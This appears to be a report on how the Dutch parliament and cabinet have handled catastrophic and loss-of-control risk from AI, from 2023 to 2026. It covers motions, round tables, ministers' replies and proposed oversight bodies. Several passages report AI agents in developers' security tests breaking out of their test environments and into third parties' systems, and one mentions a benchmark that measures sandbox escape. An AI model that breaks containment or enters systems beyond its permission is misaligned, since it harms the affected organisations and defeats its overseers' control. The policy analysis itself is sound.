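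The third document came a year and a half later, from a different cabinet. On 3 July 2026, the ministers of Foreign Affairs and of Foreign Trade and the state secretary for the digital economy presented the International AI Strategy in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026). They wrote that the strategy carried out motion no. 1160, and that the analysis of December 2024 had already met the first request.

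The wording had changed from "partly" to "already met", and the letter cites no further paper that might explain the change. The claim is correct for the threats but not for the measures, unless the promise to consider the findings in a later revision of the Security Strategy counts. A member who wanted the list of measures would have to ask for it again, since the cabinet regards this part of the motion as finished.

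A document with the title called for in the second request now exists. The letter of 3 July is addressed to the Senate (Eerste Kamer), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, and names the House motion as the one being carried out. To explain why the strategy was needed, Berendsen and colleagues cited recent advances in AI models and an increasingly intense public debate, including a papal encyclical on AI from that May. They did not repeat the motion's aim of countering disruptive autonomous systems. The strategy appeared almost 26 months after no. 1160, and the cabinet was still writing it in December 2025.

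### The 2026 incidents and Nicolaï's questions

On 26 August 2026, less than two months after that letter, OpenAI published an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents had broken through their security boundaries and into the systems of third parties. The incident was a test of the 2024 analysis. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

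On 25 September Senator Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals sent written questions about this to five members of the cabinet, citing both reports. Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, quoted the judgement in section 3.2 and asked whether the year's developments had given the government reason to revise it. Nicolaï also asked whether the services could still assume that malicious people, groups or states were the main source of danger, given that agents on a legitimate test assignment had chosen harmful methods their developer never intended.

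The incident undermines the assumption behind section 3.2 that a security threat needs somebody with bad intentions, because no hostile state or criminal had directed the agents. It does not refute the whole section. The agents broke into other organisations' systems during a test, but they did not gain control over people, and one attack cannot show that malicious users are no longer the larger problem. The case is much closer to what Six Dijkstra described in April 2024, agents that get round their safeguards and do harm through a lack of control, than to anything the services assessed eight months later.

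Most of Nicolaï's questions are about the law, and they show that the same assumption may have practical consequences. At the time, the government was consulting the public on a bill for a new intelligence services act. Under the bill, the AIVD would investigate organisations and persons whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the democratic legal order or state security. Nicolaï asked whom or what the AIVD would investigate if the danger came from an AI system that nobody had told to do harm: the company, its directors, its developers, or the system and the computers it runs on.

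There is a plausible answer for the AIVD, because the bill refers to aims "or" activities. A company whose activities create a serious danger might therefore qualify even if it means no harm. The gap looks wider for the MIVD. One of its tasks under the bill is to help prevent activities that "have the aim" of damaging the security or readiness of the armed forces. An agent that enters a military network while pursuing another goal has no such aim, and perhaps nobody behind it does either. Nicolaï asked what legal basis the military service would have in that case.

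The bill would let the services start an investigation outside their agreed priorities if an unforeseen or immediate threat arose. Nicolaï also asked whether they could use this power if an autonomous AI system suddenly began attacking vital infrastructure in the Netherlands, or whether they would first have to fit the case into one of their existing tasks.

In the passage Nicolaï quoted, the explanatory memorandum to the bill acknowledges that technologies such as AI increasingly affect national security and that the services had traditionally focused on "persons and organisations as actors". The senator asked why the bill still described the AIVD's task in terms of persons and organisations.

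Nicolaï also asked whether the AIVD, the MIVD, the NCTV and the national cyber security centre had already included the incidents in their analyses of future threats and, if not, whether they now saw a reason to. Motion no. 1160 would not oblige them to, because it asked for a single overview with no duty to update it, and by July the cabinet had declared that request met. A new assessment therefore depends on how the ministers answer the senator, and they had not yet done so on 28 September 2026.

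## What have MPs heard about catastrophic risk from experts?

The plainest expert warnings Dutch MPs have heard about AI and human extinction came outside parliament, at two public evenings in Amsterdam. House committees invited experts to talk about supervision, digital strategy, economic opportunities and data leaks. None of these meetings was about loss of control, though a guest may well have mentioned it in passing.

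### What the committees organised

The committee for Digital Affairs arranged most of the meetings. Its round table of 10 October 2024 covered how to interpret and supervise the rules on AI. The inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) called for supervisors under the AI Act to be appointed quickly in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*. It wanted existing supervisors to have priority because they know their sectors. For instance, the financial supervisors would keep overseeing banks, and the health inspectorate makers of medical devices.

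That works for AI that a bank or hospital uses for a particular task, but less well for a general-purpose model that its maker can no longer control, because such a model belongs to no sector. The RDI came closest to addressing this when it mentioned guidance, issued with the national cyber security centre, on introducing systems based on general-purpose AI without creating security risks.

On 23 September 2025 the House held a round table on the national digitalisation strategy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which protects fundamental rights under the AI Act, sent the committee a letter that day but did not take part, according to the Eerste Kamer (2025).

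The cybersecurity round table of 20 May 2026 could have covered the most capable AI models. In April, the newspaper NRC had reported that Mythos, an advanced AI model, seemed to have fallen into unauthorised hands. El Boujdaini of D66 and Kathmann submitted written questions about this and asked for answers before the round table (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Van Weel and Aerdts (2026) replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* on 1 June, twelve days after the round table.

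The committee planned that round table in response to large data leaks, and the supervisors kept to that subject. The data protection authority advised organisations to store less data and inform victims properly, as Security Management's *Digitale weerbaarheid begint bij een solide basis* (2026) reports. The health inspectorate IGJ (2026) contributed as a supervisor of information security in health care.

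The Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van donderdag 9 april 2026* (2026) mentions two technical briefings, one on proposed changes to EU digital law and another, which has no firm date yet, on the data protection authority's report about AI risks.

| Date | Committee and form | Subject | Place of AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 October 2024 | Digital Affairs, round table | Interpreting and supervising AI rules | Risks of AI in each sector |
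| 23 September 2025 | Digital Affairs, round table | National digitalisation strategy | Fundamental rights, in a letter to the committee |
| 26 March 2026 | Economic Affairs, round table | Making the most of AI's opportunities | None in the questions |
| 2 April 2026 | Digital Affairs, technical briefing | Changes to EU digital law, including the AI Act | Legal duties under the Act |
| 22 April 2026 (proposed) | Digital Affairs, technical briefing | The data protection authority's report on AI and algorithms | The main subject |
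| 20 May 2026 | Digital Affairs, round table | Cybersecurity and information security | Data leaks and weak security |

El Boujdaini, Van Dijk, Kathmann and Van den Berg also heard experts abroad, at a conference for parliamentarians in Nicosia in January 2026 with sessions on disinformation, the AI Act and jobs. Vasiliki Triga, of the Cyprus University of Technology, warned them of "ghost electorates", networks of bots that pose as real people and can discourage voters. The Staten-Generaal delegation's report, *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (2026), does not mention loss of control or extinction.

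Three of the four also took part in the "AI Days" in Brussels that April, with Kathmann joining online. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, who was drafting a report for the European Parliament, called there for an international framework for AI, which he compared to earlier treaties on strategic and potentially destabilising technologies. People who fear an AI catastrophe often propose something similar, but according to the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van drie interparlementaire bijeenkomsten over AI (AI-Days)* (2026), his reasons concerned democratic control at a time when algorithms increasingly influence decisions and public opinion.

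### The round table on AI's opportunities

In December 2025 Claire Martens-America of the VVD asked the Economic Affairs Committee for a public round table. Martens-America, in *Initiatief rondetafelgesprek / hoorzitting*, gave the main question as how the Netherlands could make the best use of the opportunities that AI "appears to offer". She proposed three blocks of 45 minutes, with at most three speakers each, and two sub-questions per block:

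- For experts from the public and semi-public sector: which current policies help the Netherlands make the most of AI, and what could be better?
- For the private sector: which government policies encourage the use of AI and which hold it back, and what does the market think should happen?
- On an AI hub: what could hubs contribute, and what should companies and the government each do to create one in the Netherlands?

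None of the six sub-questions concerns harm. Safety rules could come up only as something that encourages or hinders the use of AI, and a speaker who thought that companies should not build certain systems at all would have had no question under which to say so. An economic committee can reasonably spend two and a half hours on economic opportunities, but no House committee seems to have held a similar meeting on catastrophic risk.

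Martens-America also wanted the round table to prepare members for a plenary debate on the National AI Deltaplan, a proposal for large investments in Dutch AI. As of 9 April, that debate still had no date.

One written contribution to the round table on 26 March 2026 came from KickstartAI (2026), a foundation that the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, the bank ING, the airline KLM and the railway company NS set up to get organisations to use AI. Its examples include reducing food waste and spotting unattended objects at stations. KickstartAI wanted more room for experiments and less "stifling regulatory pressure" in advance. It noted that only 36 per cent of people in the Netherlands believed AI products did more good than harm, against 83 per cent in China, but did not discuss what the doubters were worried about. It also urged MPs to ask the cabinet for tangible results and not let the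 discussion get stuck in abstractions, which would probably leave little time for systems that do not exist yet.

Onno Eric Blom, a co-author of the Deltaplan and director of a foundation for reforming government IT, made three proposals in *Input voor Rondetafelgesprek “Optimaal Benutten van AI-kansen”*. He proposed that the government put €10–15 million into a Dutch institute in ELLIS, a European network for AI research. He also proposed that it persuade foreign AI companies to open research laboratories in the Netherlands, and that it let its own programmers work with AI.

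Blom expected AI systems to take over more and more work, and the companies and countries that own them to gain power. Many people who worry about loss of control start from the same expectation. Blom worried that the Netherlands would have no such companies and would depend on foreign ones. He attached no safety conditions to the laboratories he wanted to attract. He discussed safeguards only for AI in government programming, and these concerned personal data and keeping information in the country.

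A third paper, *Samen, slimmer, sterker* (2026), comes closer to the subject, though its link to the round table is uncertain. The paper, unsigned and dated 13 February, describes the work of the Defence Ministry's data science centre and repeats the round table's phrase about making optimal use of AI's opportunities. Its introduction lists "autonomous systems that are difficult to control" among new risks. It rejects both bans and ever more regulation as insufficient and recommends building ethics, law and safety into AI systems from the design stage, but does not return to the autonomous systems.

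Martens-America's plan allowed for nine speakers, so someone else may have raised catastrophic risk in the room. If so, they had to go outside the committee's questions.

### Two evenings in Amsterdam

For its 2023 debate, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that informs the public about extinction risk, chose the subject first and then looked for politicians. The main speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. He spoke by video link and took questions from a full 320-seat hall at Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debating centre.

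A panel followed, with Rajkowski and Lammert van Raan, an MP for the Party for the Animals. The other three members were Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; Tim Bakker, a doctoral candidate in AI at the University of Amsterdam; and Nandi Robijns of the Interior Ministry, which later sent the House the paper on generative AI. The panel members had received the moderator's questions in advance.

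The organisers said openly that they hoped the experts would influence the MPs and so make policies to reduce the risk more likely. They had already met several MPs and parliamentary assistants. In their experience, articles in the mainstream media, a good network and good policy proposals helped to get such meetings. They also had a volunteer lobbyist and a freelance publicist. The evening cost less than €2,000 and took two people about four weeks of full-time work.

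Afterwards the Observatory reported that both MPs had initiated a follow-up meeting, and that one had suggested discussing "what politics should do". A journalist in the audience said that existential risk from AI was "now suddenly a thing". The organisers did not expect the two MPs to bring about new policy by themselves. They thought that MPs were extremely busy, that AI risk was "just one of fifty issues" for them, and that they probably did not yet understand it thoroughly. But they thought MPs might make time for more experts and use what they heard in questions and motions.

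This is the organisers' account, written to encourage others to hold similar debates, and it describes the MPs' mood just after the event. The requests for another meeting are the most solid part of it, because politicians can be polite about an event without asking for another.

Several people in the audience told the organisers that they would have preferred more of a debate, since most of the panel agreed. The Observatory had chosen not to invite a sceptic because it thought that one might reduce its chance of achieving its goals, and that people could already hear the opposing view in many other places. This is understandable for a campaign, but it made the evening less useful to Rajkowski and Van Raan. They heard the case for taking extinction seriously but not how its supporters would answer a well-informed opponent, and other members would surely object if the two MPs raised the subject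 in the House.

According to Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement, *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, was to open the second evening by video link. Dekker-Abdulaziz would then join a panel with Brakel and Joep Meindertsma, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI. Pakhuis de Zwijger introduced her as the MP behind a recent motion for more safety research.

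### Do present harms come first?

Critics of the debate on existential risk often argue that it distracts from harm that AI is already doing. On 12 December 2025, the Dutch experts Zaga, Guest, Dobbe and colleagues (2025) made a related argument in *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future*, which they addressed to the outgoing cabinet and the parties in both chambers that were forming a new one. They objected to the AI Deltaplan and other investment proposals, which in their view often relied on assumptions without scientific evidence.

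They wrote that "AI" had become a marketing term for products that often don't work as promised, and that hasty automation had already hurt people. They cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automated processes did great harm to families, and chatbots that reports had linked to psychosis and deaths. They argued that politicians should therefore separate hype from science, start from actual problems and enforce the laws that already protect people.

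The letter does not mention extinction, but its reference list includes an essay by Dobbe on "safety washing" at the 2023 British AI Safety Summit and an article by other researchers against unscientific claims about AGI. The letter's argument is easy to extend to existential risk. If companies exaggerate what their products can do, warnings that the same products may soon escape human control could be part of the sales pitch, and politicians who spend time on those warnings have less left for people whom an algorithm has already wronged.

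AI systems do not need a genuine understanding of people or the world to do damage, as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed. They can therefore be dangerous even if, as Zaga and colleagues wrote, they have no such understanding. Companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but that does not determine how dangerous the products are. Russell and other academics who give similar warnings do not depend on selling a chatbot.

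The House's agenda also gives reason to doubt the claim about distraction. Its committees spent so little time with experts on catastrophic risk that the subject can hardly have crowded out discrimination or privacy. At the March 2026 round table, the questions about economic opportunity left out both kinds of harm.

The argument is stronger for research money, because a grant for work on future AI systems cannot also pay for a study of today's welfare algorithms. But some remedies would serve both causes. Zaga and colleagues asked for a scientific procedure to check claims about AI before the government spends public money on it, and for a public AI council with broad representation from civil society. The council could also consider loss of control if someone put it on the agenda.

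MPs do not appear to have heard the two sides answer each other. Nobody had invited a sceptic to the first Amsterdam evening, and the letter's signatories wrote about other matters. Official advisers did not set out both sides either. The Advisory Council on International Affairs mentioned in a letter to a minister that some experts portray AI as an existential danger to humanity, but gave this only half a sentence before turning to society's dependence on technology.

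### Did any of this lead to a motion?

Motion no. 986, on safety research, cannot have come from the Amsterdam debate, because parliament had already passed it, as the Existential Risk Observatory noted. The Observatory did not claim credit for the motion, but it somewhat overstated the text by describing it as a call for more research. The government only had to consider how to encourage more research.

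The Observatory did not say which MPs it had met in the earlier meetings or when, so it may have spoken with Dekker-Abdulaziz or an assistant before March 2023. The motion's technical vocabulary suggests that somebody involved knew the field, but the only source it cites is the Scientific Council for Government Policy. Rajkowski had shared a panel with Brakel the year before she co-signed the 2024 motion on losing control of AI. That may have made her more receptive, but in the debate she referred to the same council, not the Amsterdam evening.

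Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, who each agreed to join one of the Amsterdam panels, also tabled the October 2023 motion that raised the idea of an advisory body on AI. This is the most suggestive overlap between advocates and a motion, but it is weak evidence of influence because the two MPs had been working together on AI motions since March 2023 and the motion does not mention existential risk.

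Of the House's own meetings, the round table of 23 September 2025 was the best timed, coming six days before the committee discussed the digitalisation strategy with State Secretary Van Marum, according to the Tweede Kamer. On the day of that discussion, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra tabled their motion for a council of independent AI experts. The round table may have strengthened their case, but the idea of an advisory body was already two years old.

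The influence of the round table on opportunities is harder to trace. Thirteen days after it, Kathmann and Patijn (2026) asked the government in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Patijn* to draw up plans with employers and workers for each sector that adopts AI. They were concerned about job security, which was not really the message of KickstartAI or Blom. In June, written questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2026) asked for a timetable for an ELLIS institute, which Blom had recommended, and for an AI Safety Institute, which he had not. Others also wanted the ELLIS institute, and a group of researchers was already working to set it up.

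In August 2025 advocates also offered the Senate's digitalisation committee a 45-minute briefing on advanced AI (*Aanbod technische briefing ontwikkelingen in geavanceerde AI*, 2025). They wanted to discuss a Dutch facility for testing AI and the lessons of Britain's AI Security Institute, and they stressed the need to act quickly.

The influence that is easiest to trace came from the public rather than experts. On 1 June 2026 the House held its V-100, a yearly event at which members of the public help it examine the government's annual reports. The House had set aside an hour for MPs to talk with participants about AI and future generations (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Three days later a House committee sent the cabinet questions under the same title. The first was what the government would do if AI became smarter than people (Aerdts, 2026, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en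 Klimaat*).

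## How have ministers answered questions about extinction and loss of control?

Between March 2023 and October 2026, members of the House sent the cabinet at least six sets of written questions prompted by warnings about advanced AI. Up to June 2026, ministers usually agreed that the worries were serious and then wrote about the harms that the AI Act covers. The plainest reply went to members of the public, who asked in June 2026 where the government would stop the development of AI. State Secretary Aerdts told them that no such limit exists.

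### The call for a pause

On 30 March 2023, two days after the House's debates on AI, Leijten asked Van Huffelen about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories, including hundreds of prominent people in technology, wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leijten asked whether Van Huffelen agreed with a pause in the "use" of far-reaching AI, whereas the pause proposed in the letter would have left existing systems running.

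Van Huffelen answered on 27 June, in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023). She recognised the concerns and thought it good that the signatories had raised them. But she objected that they wrote largely about future developments, while generative AI was already affecting education and spreading disinformation. She wrote that "these consequences are not solved by a pause."

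That is true, but the signatories wanted time to make the next systems safe before anyone built them, not a cure for disinformation. Van Huffelen did not say whether a pause would help make the next systems safe or what its drawbacks would be. She called the letter a boost for the Dutch and European approach and pointed to the AI Act, then still under negotiation, which would keep AI systems off the market until they met its requirements. The Act would restrict selling a system, but a company can train one without selling it.

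The answer contained little new. The research programmes she mentioned were already running, and the cabinet had already promised its paper on generative AI, though she did promise to report on the paper's progress before the summer. She also cited the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which had written that nobody can predict the effects of new AI on public values, and concluded that the government should keep listening and take a "learning approach". Three years later, the V-100 participants received much the same argument.

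### The OpenAI employees' letter

In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees warned that the company was reckless and that nobody supervised it properly. In their letter they described risks ranging from growing inequality and manipulation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. In her questions of 10 June, Rajkowski mentioned inequality and disinformation, and then asked which other dangers the minister saw.

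Beljaarts replied on 9 September, in *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)* (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024). The minister recognised "the risks that are named in the letter", which taken literally includes extinction, but discussed only the two that Rajkowski had named. Less than eleven weeks earlier, Van Huffelen had acknowledged long-term threats from AI in the reply to Volt. Beljaarts, who belonged to the next cabinet, did not repeat or withdraw that acknowledgement.

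Rajkowski asked what the government could do before the AI Act applied in full. Beljaarts answered that it could act only against things that were already illegal, for instance under privacy or discrimination law. The rules for general-purpose models would apply from August 2025. Until then, the European Commission was asking companies to comply voluntarily. The ministry had also given two Dutch supervisors a total of €3.1 million to prepare.

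The Act's outright bans would take effect in February 2025, but even for these, member states had another six months to arrange enforcement. In the meantime, anyone harmed by a banned system could go to a civil court.

Rajkowski also asked whether the minister would talk to the Commission, with European colleagues if necessary, about getting OpenAI to become more open at short notice. Beljaarts replied that the Commission was already talking to AI companies while drawing up codes of practice, and could approach a developer if it received signals of harm. He said the Netherlands was in close contact with the Commission through the AI Board, where the member states meet, but he did not undertake to raise OpenAI there. He did mention that OpenAI forbids the use of its products for political influence, which is little reassurance in reply to a letter arguing that outsiders should not have to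 rely on the company's word.

The one new undertaking was to send the House the results of a study on an AI advisory council that autumn.

### Assistants that act on their own

In February 2026, CDA member Zwinkels asked about an NRC article on a fast-growing autonomous assistant that an expert had called a "disaster waiting to happen". Such an assistant can send emails, buy things or agree to contracts on its user's behalf. Zwinkels asked whether the state secretary shared experts' worries about security, privacy, human control and mental health, and which risk was most urgent.

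"Yes, I share those concerns," Aerdts wrote on 29 April, in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026). She did not rank the risks, but her first example was that users may lose control over what their assistants do. She added that it may become unclear who is responsible for an assistant's actions, and that attackers could take over accounts if an assistant has access to many apps.

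This is a limited loss of control, because a user who no longer knows where an assistant sends personal data can still delete the assistant, and its maker can usually shut it down. In 2024, Six Dijkstra was worried about a system that nobody could switch off.

Aerdts came close to discussing an off switch when Zwinkels asked how the government ensured human control in defence, health care and vital infrastructure. Under the AI Act, people must be able to understand what a high-risk system can do, monitor it and stop it. A company that cannot reduce the risks of such a system may not offer it for that purpose. The cabinet therefore accepts that some systems should not be offered, but only for a particular use, such as assessing pupils or treating patients, and the underlying model may remain available for other uses.

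Zwinkels asked how adequate the existing rules were. Aerdts described the rules at length but did not say whether they were adequate. Aerdts also wrote that the models' far-reaching autonomy and ability to interact with other hardware and software "may possibly" create systemic risks under the Act.

Most of the promises concerned the government's own use of AI. They included a revised position on generative AI and a draft framework for deciding when public bodies should use it, both due in 2026. Aerdts also urged people to be very reluctant to use experimental assistants such as OpenClaw and to keep them away from confidential data.

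### Mythos

El Boujdaini and Kathmann sent their questions about Anthropic's Mythos model five days before Zwinkels got an answer. They asked about cyberattacks, stolen models and unauthorised access, so the reply of 1 June is mainly about what people might do with AI. The most pressing danger Van Weel and Aerdts described was that advanced models can find software weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, which leaves less time to repair them before an attack.

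The two ministers did not consider Mythos a special case. They wrote that open models, which anyone can download, were getting closer to the most advanced closed ones, and that much of an AI product's ability comes from the software built around the model. As evidence, they cited leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They also advised restraint in using Mythos to look for weak spots in government systems, because using it this way would make the Netherlands more dependent on a foreign supplier.

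The members asked whether makers of advanced AI should have to disclose more about their security measures, incidents and the risk of misuse. Van Weel and Aerdts answered that it was "still too early" for extra requirements, because the duties under the AI Act had only recently taken effect. The rules for general-purpose models had applied for ten months by then.

The ministers' own point about open models weakens the case for waiting, although it is sensible to see how a law works before adding to it. If models that anyone can download will soon do what Mythos does, the government has less time to decide, and no supervisor can recall every copy once people have downloaded them.

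The new undertaking was a study, running until September 2026, of how to set up an independent AI safety institute on the British example.

### "There is no limit"

The House organises the V-100 together with the Court of Audit, which checks central government's spending. In *Talking about AI in the Dutch parliament*, Heijman writes that a hundred young people took part, and calls AI's effect on future generations a very important subject that parliament had overlooked. Heijman was particularly glad of the group's question about AI and learning. The answer was that the government knew of no study yet that covered every level of education.

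In their first question, about AI becoming smarter than people, the participants also asked where the limit lay "at which we stop the further development of AI or regulate it further". No member of the House had asked this so directly in the earlier written questions. Aerdts answered within twelve days, on 16 June, in *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en de impact op toekomstige generaties* (Aerdts, 2026), also published as letter no. 1522 in series 26 643.

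Aerdts described a gradual change in which AI would get better at more and more tasks, outperform many people at a growing number of them, and steadily have more effect on work, education and the economy. On this view, there is no particular day on which AI becomes smarter than people, so no plan for that day is needed. The cabinet did not want to commit to one scenario. It would follow developments closely, and government and society would decide how to respond "on the basis of which impact arises".

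This works well for harms that build up slowly and can be undone. If AI starts to displace translators, a government can see it in the employment figures and pay for retraining. It does not work for a catastrophe, after which there may be nothing left to adjust. A cabinet that takes several scenarios seriously would want at least one in which AI improves faster than ministries can react, or in which people can no longer correct it. The letter contains no such scenario and no mention of extinction or loss of control.

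Aerdts answered the second part directly: "There is no limit at which AI development is banned." The AI Act bans some systems because their risk is unacceptable, and it sets requirements for others, such as those that select job applicants. It places extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, based partly on whether the computing power used in training exceeds a threshold. A company that crosses this threshold takes on those duties but may still train a larger model.

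The state secretary added that the EU can change the Act's risk categories as AI develops. A stricter rule could therefore follow later, but the state secretary did not say what would have to happen first. GroenLinks-PvdA had received almost the same answer about AGI in 2024, though without the explicit no given to the V-100 participants.

The cabinet has some good reasons not to name a limit. Experts disagree about what to measure, and a threshold based on computing power can go out of date when somebody finds a way to train a model with less of it. The Netherlands acting alone also cannot stop a company in California. These reasons would have been worth giving to the participants, but in the letter Aerdts explained the absence of a limit only by describing current law.

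The third question was whether dependence on American AI companies made the Dutch government less willing or able to regulate them. Aerdts did not think so and cited the AI Act, which covers every AI system on the European market, wherever it was built. The cabinet still considered it essential to reduce that dependence, so that nobody could use access to AI to put pressure on the Netherlands.

That pressure had already become real. Dassen asked about it in a committee debate on 25 June. Five days later, Aerdts (2026) explained in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* that Anthropic had suspended access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because of an American export ban. The Dutch cabinet had received no warning. A government can thus take a frontier model away from its users, at least if the company falls under its laws. Dassen was concerned about how losing access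 would affect Dutch competitiveness.

Other V-100 questions were about money. The AI Deltaplan proposes an institute for AI's impact and safety to inform politicians about the effects on society. Aerdts confirmed that the national budget contained no money to carry out the plan.

### Did the cabinet's view move?

Between June 2023 and June 2026, three cabinets answered these questions. Their replies differ less than the triggers do.

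| Question and date of answer | Does the cabinet accept the risk? | Threshold for stopping | Who is responsible | New undertaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leijten, 27 June 2023 | Recognises the concerns, but discusses present harms | None; a pause would not solve present harms | Companies, users, scientists, citizens and governments together | Progress report on the generative AI paper |
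| Rajkowski, 9 September 2024 | Recognises the risks in the letter, but discusses disinformation and inequality | None | The Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models | Results of the study on an advisory council |
| Zwinkels, 29 April 2026 | Yes, including users' loss of control over assistants | Only for high-risk uses | Makers and users, with supervisors watching | Framework for AI in government |
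| El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 1 June 2026 | Yes, for cyberattacks and dependence | None | The Commission for the models; organisations for their own security | Study of a safety institute |
| V-100, 16 June 2026 | Expects AI to outperform many people; silent on extinction | None, stated outright | Government and society, within EU law | Keep following AI and adjust policy |

The cabinet became more willing to discuss AI that acts by itself. In 2023 Van Huffelen treated the danger as something for the future, whereas in 2026 Aerdts gave a small, present-day example of people losing control. If anything, the cabinet became less willing to discuss extinction. Volt received the clearest acknowledgement of that risk in June 2024, and none of the later answers in the table builds on it. The security services' analysis of December 2024, with its "certainly not", may have made ministers more cautious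 about the subject, but they do not mention the analysis in these replies.

All five answers rely on the AI Act, but the reasons changed as the law did. In 2023 the cabinet was waiting for the EU to agree on the Act. In 2024 the Act was in force, but the relevant rules did not yet apply. By June 2026 the rules for the largest models did apply, but the cabinet considered it too soon to judge or extend them. Each position was reasonable when the cabinet took it, but together they gave the cabinet a reason not to go beyond the Act throughout those three years.

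Responsibility moved towards Brussels over the same period because, by law, the Commission supervises the most powerful models. A Dutch minister can therefore give a member of the House a full and accurate answer but have no power over the company concerned. The minister can still press the Commission to act. Rajkowski asked for this in 2024 and did not get a commitment.

Ministers did get quicker. Leijten, Rajkowski and Zwinkels each waited between 82 and 91 days, El Boujdaini and Kathmann 38.

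### After the break-ins

The questions became more specific after AI models broke into the systems of real organisations. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that a configuration error had given three of its models internet access during security tests, and that the models had then entered the systems of three organisations. El Boujdaini and Zwinkels (2026) asked about this on 19 August in *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini (D66) en Zwinkels (CDA)*.

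They first asked whether any of the organisations were Dutch. They then asked which rules require companies to close off the environments where they test advanced models, and whether the state secretary would work towards such rules if none existed. They also suggested independent testing, giving the example of SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests from the British AI Security Institute that measures whether a model can break out of a closed environment.

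Their most concrete proposal was to require developers to report escapes to a supervisor and the organisations affected, as companies already must after a data leak. Beljaarts had written in 2024 that makers of models with systemic risks must report incidents to the AI Office as soon as possible. The two members' proposal would add the duty to inform affected organisations. It would also cover models still being tested, some of which may fall under the Act's exception for research. If the cabinet agreed, it would go beyond its position of 1 June that it was too early for extra requirements.

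On 14 September, Aerdts (2026), in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*, told the House that the answers would be late because the questions concerned very recent developments and the bodies involved had to analyse them further. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*, replied on 5 October, 47 days after the members sent their questions.

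By then, ministers also had to answer questions from Stoffer, of the orthodox Protestant SGP, who had asked about the security risks of advanced AI on 10 September. He began by citing two news reports. In one, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In the other, an Anthropic employee said there was a chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Leijten and Rajkowski had also asked questions in response to letters about the most serious dangers, but they did not mention extinction in them.

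The researcher was Jacob Coxon, aged 27. According to EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026), colleagues replied to his message on X by putting the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Like the survey that the cabinet cited in 2024, these replies are opinions, but from far fewer people. However, those people work with systems that outsiders have not seen, and someone who gives up a job to issue a warning is probably not doing it to promote the product.

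The subject was also getting harder to treat as a fringe concern. In June the cabinet had told young people that there was no point at which AI development had to stop. Three months later, in the days after Stoffer's questions, NRC reported that a senior figure at Anthropic wanted AI companies to slow down while they still could, and that competing companies agreed that development should be slower and supervised. Nicolaï cited both articles in the Senate questions of 25 September.

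Stoffer also had to wait for a reply. Aerdts (2026) explained on 30 September, in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*, that several ministries needed to agree on the text. Aerdts sent the reply, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* (Aerdts, 2026), on 26 October, also on behalf of the Minister of Justice and Security. There were differences to reconcile, because the Ministry of Justice and Security had given the House the 2024 analysis that dismissed the end of humanity, while the more open reply to Volt came from the digital portfolio.

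The next day El Boujdaini used a faster procedure, the oral question. El Boujdaini (2026), in *Het bericht 'Anthropic waarschuwt richting beursgang'*, submitted a question to Aerdts about a news report that Anthropic, ahead of its stock market listing, had warned that AI could become a safety problem for the world. A month earlier, Nieuws.nl (2026) had reported in *Anthropic noemt AI risico voor mensheid in beursgangdocument* that the company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic and existential risks to humanity". Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage does not reveal how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But a prospectus is a legal document, so a minister cannot easily dismiss the warning as publicity. The Speaker decides which oral questions the House hears in its weekly question hour, and the minister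 must answer those in the chamber the same day.

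## Did the House get an independent body to warn of AI risks?

When members asked about advanced AI, ministers usually promised to follow developments closely. Members also cared who would do the monitoring, and since 2023 they have tabled at least three motions for a new body: a coordination centre, a team of experts and an AI council. By early December 2026 there was no sign that any of these had been set up in the form the motions described. The government had a general council on digitalisation, whose members included some of the government's own people, and was still considering an institute to test AI models.

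### Coordinating, advising and testing

The proposed bodies would do quite different work. A centre where civil servants share knowledge cannot determine whether a new model will break out of a test environment, and an institute that can determine this may have no say over policy.

| Body | Task | Power | Use against loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination centre | Brings ministries, supervisors and agencies together | Whatever authority ministers give it within government | Can make sure that somebody in government is responsible for the problem |
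| Advisory council | Follows AI and advises the government | None over companies; ministers can reject its advice | Can warn early, if it may choose its own subjects |
| Testing institute | Examines models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | None, unless a law gives it access to models | Can discover a danger in a particular model |
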